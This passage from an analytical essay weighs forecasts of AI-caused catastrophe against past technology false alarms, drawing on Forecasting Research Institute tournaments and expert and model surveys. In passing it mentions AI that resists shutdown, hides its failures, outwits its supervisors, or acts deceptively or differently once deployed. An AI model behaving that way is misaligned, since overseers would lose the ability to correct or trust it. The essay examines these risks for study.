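Ben Landau-Taylor's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, April 2026) offers a much better version of the argument. It covers popular predictions, starting after the First World War, that technology would destroy civilisation. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin expected bombers to wipe out European civilisation in the next war. The Second World War killed about 7% of Europeans, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War, which was fought with pikes and muskets. Later generations feared radioactive fallout, overpopulation, mineral depletion, pollution, nuclear winter and a planet too hot to live on.

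Landau-Taylor sees the same process each time. Serious thinkers describe something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough. Then others, or sometimes the same people, vividly describe how it could happen within a decade or two, and the public hears only that part. After twenty or thirty years most people lose interest, though no one has refuted the original argument. In this view, the mistake is going from "possible" to "soon", and people keep making it because such stories have a large audience.

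The list is better evidence than the coffee example because Landau-Taylor chose the predictions for their popularity. But several of them haven't clearly failed. There has been no large nuclear war, so the prediction that one would destroy civilisation is untested. Pollution fell partly because, after people raised the alarm, rich countries made factories clean up their waste. Warnings about the climate concern future decades.

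Even a long list of clear false alarms would mainly show that public alarm is a poor signal of danger. If alarm is equally common for dangerous and safe technologies, the likelihood ratio is 1, and alarm about AI should not change our estimate. Alarm would be evidence against danger only if safe technologies were more likely to cause it than dangerous ones.

The record of past warnings counts against AI risk itself only if someone chose the warnings without knowing how they turned out, and if there is a reason why the earlier failed predictions bear on this mechanism. Human adaptation may be such a reason. Many predictions of famine and shortage failed because people noticed the problem early and grew more food or found new deposits. People may adapt again if AI systems fail in small and obvious ways before they can do great harm. But the older cases would be a poor guide if a system could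 hide its failures or prevent people from correcting them.

Every list of past predictions of human extinction has a failure rate of 100%, however great the danger was, because nobody would have survived to record one that came true. Our survival is still some evidence about the risk, but a short list puts only a weak upper limit on it. If ten technologies had each carried a 10% chance of wiping out humanity, we would have had a 35% chance of surviving all ten.

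Landau-Taylor doesn't claim that the pattern refutes any single prediction. He accepts that the destructive power of technology grows over time, and says people should judge each warning on its technical merits.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various risks. For four months they forecast disasters, wrote down their reasons and tried to persuade one another. Hadshar reports their median forecasts for AI:

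| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Estimates within each group varied widely around the median. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.25% or less, and another quarter put it at 12% or more.

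Base rates played only a small part in the teams' stated reasons. One team thought that the logistics of killing nearly everyone made extinction very unlikely on "even the most expansive interpretation of the base rate". Several others pointed out that people had been predicting AGI for decades and had always been too early. Their reference class was forecasts by AI enthusiasts, which supported a low estimate.

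Most of the other reasons were about how AI could or couldn't cause extinction. Worried forecasters mentioned engineered diseases, AI that improves itself and AI that prevents people from shutting it down. Sceptics replied that two million people live in the Sahara and that an AI system would gain nothing from hunting down remote tribes. Such survivors matter for the figure of 0.38%, because the tournament's definition of extinction excludes a disaster that leaves 10,000 people alive.

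Few people changed their minds. In a later project, the institute asked a group of worried experts and a group of sceptics, mostly superforecasters, to look for the causes of their disagreement. The worried group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. They searched for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would bring their forecasts closer together. The answer to one of the best questions they found would, on average, narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

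Experts on AI also disagree among themselves, and *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that those who knew least about AI safety were the least worried. Perhaps the arguments that AI is dangerous persuade people who study them. But people who are already worried may be more likely to study them, and the survey results are consistent with both explanations.

The forecasts could not be scored until 2100, so the organisers rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. The superforecasters who did this best had a median of 0.088% for extinction, and the five AI experts who did it best had a median of 0.24%, both far below the rest of their groups. Hadshar notes that the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, who form a small community and often discuss forecasts. Their high scores may therefore reflect how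 well they know each other's views rather than how well they forecast extinction.

Some of the shorter-term questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, published in September 2025, checked 38 of them. Both groups had underestimated AI:

| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
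| Score on MATH, a set of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The record of overoptimistic AI forecasts was a bad guide to these questions. If the four were independent, their results would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on how fast AI was improving, so they are closer to one independent result than to four. Over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as energy and weapons, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Neither group's individual forecasters beat a simple rule that extended recent trends.

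Being right about AI progress may make the experts slightly more credible about extinction, but most of their disagreement with the superforecasters was about something else. After the tournament, the organisers asked many of the participants to suppose that AGI would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%, which was still six times as high.

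The institute also tested Hickman's idea directly and found no significant correlation between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risks. So track records don't yet show whom to believe about extinction. More of the questions will have answers in 2030.

### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

For other kinds of disasters, forecasters can often start from a count. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* finds 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, a rate of about 2% a year. The rate for events that killed at least 10% is about 0.2% a year. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, counted four natural pandemics in the past hundred years that each killed at least about a million people. That rate gives a 34% chance of another within ten years. Six members' own estimates ranged from 10% to 30%, with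 a combined figure of 22%. Anyone who disagrees can check the list of pandemics and dispute the adjustment from 34% to 22%.

Forecasts about AI have no such list to draw on. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked a panel of experts, in May and June 2026, to estimate the chance that AI would cause the death of over 10% of humanity. It described one future in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and another in which it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. The experts' median estimate for such a catastrophe by 2050 was 1% in the first future and 5% in the second.

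The forecasters gave causal reasons. One was that fast progress leaves less time for governments and companies to adapt. Some expected smaller accidents to frighten people into taking precautions before anything could kill a tenth of humanity, but others were less confident.

Without any assumption about the speed of progress, the same panel gave AI a 2% chance of causing such a catastrophe by 2050, and gave 4.2% for a catastrophe from any cause. The historical rate of 0.2% a year implies about 5% over that period. The experts' total is therefore close to the historical frequency, but they seem to attribute about half of it to a cause that contributed nothing to the record. If so, they must think that the older dangers, such as war and disease, have become less deadly. (Medians for separate questions don't have to add up, so this is only a rough comparison.)

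The Forecasting Research Institute began publishing forecasts by AI models in September 2026. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the median forecast of four leading models as a 0.47% chance of an AI catastrophe by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. For 2050 the models ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. An AI model had matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark that July, which is a good reason to trust such models on ordinary questions. It is a weaker reason to trust them on AI catastrophe, because they have presumably read the same arguments and estimates as everyone else and so add little independent evidence about an event with no precedent.

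Some figures look alarming because they use a lower threshold for catastrophe. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts, who gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) explains that an outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused a loss of more than $100 billion, a million deaths, or severe damage to democracy or privacy. The survey's result is therefore consistent with the other panel's estimate of a 0.3% chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2030.

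Forecasters can use ordinary statistics for some of these lower thresholds. For example, the FBI received reports of nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses in 2025, about twice as much as in 2022. A forecaster can extend that trend and check the result every year.

The most alarming statements came from AI researchers. Scribner (2026) reported in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that a warning by researchers at Anthropic drew wide attention in early September 2026. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at over 10%. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of people irreversibly losing control of AI in the very near term. Hinton told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable", but added that nobody really knew how to make a sensible estimate.

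| Forecast | Event | Figure | Rests mainly on |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* | Any cause kills 10% of humanity | 0.2% a year | Frequency |
| Samotsvety | A natural pandemic kills a million people within ten years | 22% | Frequency, then judgement |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative | AI causes great harm within five years | At least 10% for 18 of 24 risks | Judgement, with frequencies for some risks |
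| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI kills 10% of humanity by 2050 | 2% | Judgement about mechanisms |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AI models | AI kills 10% of humanity by 2050 | 6% | Judgement about mechanisms |
| Hubinger | AI kills everyone within ten years | Over 10% | Judgement about a mechanism |

Ten years without a catastrophe from AI, like surviving the Cold War, would be strong evidence against only the most extreme forecasts. They would favour a forecast of 0.1% for the decade over one of 10% by only 1.1 to 1.

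Harford hopes we can learn about larger AI accidents from smaller ones, as we do with asteroids. Freitas-Groff tried to extrapolate from the accidents on record in 2023, but found too few deaths to fit any curve and called the results uninformative. There may soon be more accidents to count. The institute's panel gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an event caused by AI would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Even with more data, the method would work only if small accidents and a loss of control come from the same process. If AI becomes dangerous in a new way once it can outwit the people who supervise it, accidents with weaker systems would not help us estimate that danger.

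The Cosmos Institute considers an overall probability of doom unfalsifiable and would rather researchers test specific claims about the mechanism, such as whether a certain kind of training makes a model deceptive, or whether a model that behaves well in safety tests behaves differently once people are using it. These experiments don't yield a probability of extinction, but they can show within months that a claim is wrong, and they test the part of the argument for which there is no historical record.
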